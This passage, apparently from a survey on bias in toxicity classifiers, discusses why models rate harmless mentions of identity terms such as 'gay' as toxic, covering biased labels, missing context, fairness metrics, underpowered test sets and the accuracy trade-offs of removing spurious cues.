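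In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested RoBERTa on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared an irrelevant cue, "!!" at the end of a sentence, with a cue that matters in combination with others, the number of words the two sentences share. They measured how easily a simple classifier could extract each cue from the model. Balancing the data lowered this measure from 47.6 to 10.2 for "!!" but barely changed it for shared words, from 3.5 to 3.6. Traces of an identity term in a retrained model are therefore weak evidence of bias unless they also change its decisions on harmless text.

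### Biased labels

If raters wrongly mark harmless mentions of a group as toxic, a model that fits their labels will repeat the mistake. Better labels should then help more than a new training objective. Zhou and colleagues found that they did for dialect bias, and Goyal and colleagues showed that using a different pool of raters can change how a model scores comments containing "Muslim" or "queer".

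When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the labels they had changed for dialect, they agreed with 84% of the changes. A similar method would not work for identity terms, because replacing the name of a minority group with that of a majority group changes the meaning of a sentence, so the new version may deserve a different label.

Biased labels can also hide an improvement. In one test tweet that raters had marked toxic, the writer wishes to be less annoying and adds, "I even piss myself off." The model trained on the easiest third of the data also labeled it toxic, while the model trained on the hardest third labeled it harmless, which was counted as an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that F1 on these labels is not fully reliable.

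Correct labels can produce the association too, because people use "gay" in real attacks. Researchers cannot easily separate this cause from incorrect labels without a corrected copy of the data. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) uses artificially biased labels for Civil Comments because nothing in the data set marks which labels are reliable.

### Missing information

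Missing context is a poor explanation for why classifiers rate "I am a gay man" as toxic. It should cause errors on replies, quotations and reclaimed slurs, but this sentence can be understood on its own. Showing annotators the previous comment changed only about 5% of labels on randomly chosen comments, and most classifiers gained little from receiving it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that some guessing is unavoidable, because people leave out what they expect readers to know. For example, someone who asks who the US president is usually means the current one, not the president in 2019 or in a television series. When there is too little context for a good guess, Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model to abstain or ask for clarification. A website could send the comments a model abstains on to a moderator, but comments about gay people would still wait longer if the model was unsure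 about them more often.

### A target that differs from the aim

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments. Harmless comments containing "gay" make up 0.2% of the Wikipedia data, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If this is why bias survives, giving these comments more weight should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the same data and it helped, but about two thirds of the unevenness remained.

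A classifier can also score well on a fairness measure while being inaccurate. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 older language models on 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning white people. Each model's gap is the difference between the percentages of comments it labelled toxic in the two halves. OPT-66B had a gap of only 0.2 percentage points, but its accuracy was 29.5%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, it probably labelled nearly everything toxic. Choosing by the gap alone would still favour OPT-66B over J2-Large, which had a gap of 7.4 points but an accuracy of 59.7%.

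Some developers also care less about false alarms than about missed abuse. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), machine learning practitioners chose between three toxicity classifiers. After seeing only accuracy figures, 88% chose the same one, and most explained that they would rather flag too much than too little. Retraining is unlikely to remove false alarms if the people choosing the final model accept them in order to catch abuse.

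### Tests too small to show a gain

Some retrained models may have improved without the test detecting it. Zhou and colleagues tested on only about 290 harmless tweets with identity terms. At a false positive rate near 10%, the choice of tweets alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The variation they report between training runs does not include this uncertainty.

A researcher would need about 3,200 harmless tweets per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 10% to 8%. About 1,200 would be enough if both models scored the same tweets and disagreed on 6% of them. In a later experiment by Lu and colleagues, the same bias-only method had a much lower false positive rate. That result is consistent with the earlier test having been too small, though the training setups also differed.

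Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services used about five million queries and found that "gay" raised scores, so small test sets cannot explain that bias. Unfair comparisons can exaggerate the success of retraining, for example, when the test sentences resemble the added training data.

### Whether ignoring a predictive word costs accuracy

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between one feature and a label is spurious. On this view, a model loses nothing worth keeping when it stops relying on single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky disagree, arguing that if developers balanced every combination of words as well as every single word, the data would contain nothing to learn, and that many default associations reflect real knowledge about the world.

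Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that deciding which associations to remove requires knowledge of the task, and not only counts of how often each word appears with each label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" predicts a favourable review. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, so a model should ignore the change. Now suppose half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones use a negation such as "wasn't". "Delicious" then predicts nothing on its own, but replacing it with "disappointing" still reverses the meaning of a review.

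An identity term should affect a toxicity score in some sentences but not in others. Changing "gay" to "straight" in "I am a gay man" should not affect the score, but changing "Muslims" to "Mondays" in "I hate Muslims" should. Experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest that removing information a model sometimes needs can reduce its accuracy. Removing information about shared words from the model's representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, while removing information about "!!" did not.

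Khani and Liang show that dropping even a redundant cue can make a model less accurate when the training data is limited. In their simplest example, the correct answer is y = 2a + 2b, and the extra cue is s = a + cb for a fixed number c. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so it gives no information about b. Training selects the smallest weights that fit this example. Without the cue, the model learns y = 2a. With the cue, it learns y = a + s, which equals 2a + cb. Using the cue therefore reduces the error if c is 1.5 but doubles it if c is −2.

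The effect of dropping a cue therefore depends on which comments the model is later used on. Balancing the data so that the cue and the label are independent does not remove the problem, since Khani and Liang prove that a model that keeps the cue can still do better or worse than one that drops it. In their experiments, which included toxic comments, removing the cue lowered average accuracy but helped some groups and hurt others.

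Self-training recovered most of the loss. In this method, the model without the cue learns from labels that the model with the cue assigns to extra text. For toxicity, this could bring back the original problem. If the model with the cue labels harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the model without it can learn the same mistakes from other words in those comments.

Methods meant to remove the association often reduce a toxicity classifier's measured performance only slightly. Dixon and colleagues' balanced model lost only 0.001 in AUC on ordinary comments, and Ramponi and Tonelli's replacement method lowered F1 by about two points on three of four platforms. The loss could disappear on a site where most comments containing "gay" are harmless, since a model without the association could be more accurate there than the original.
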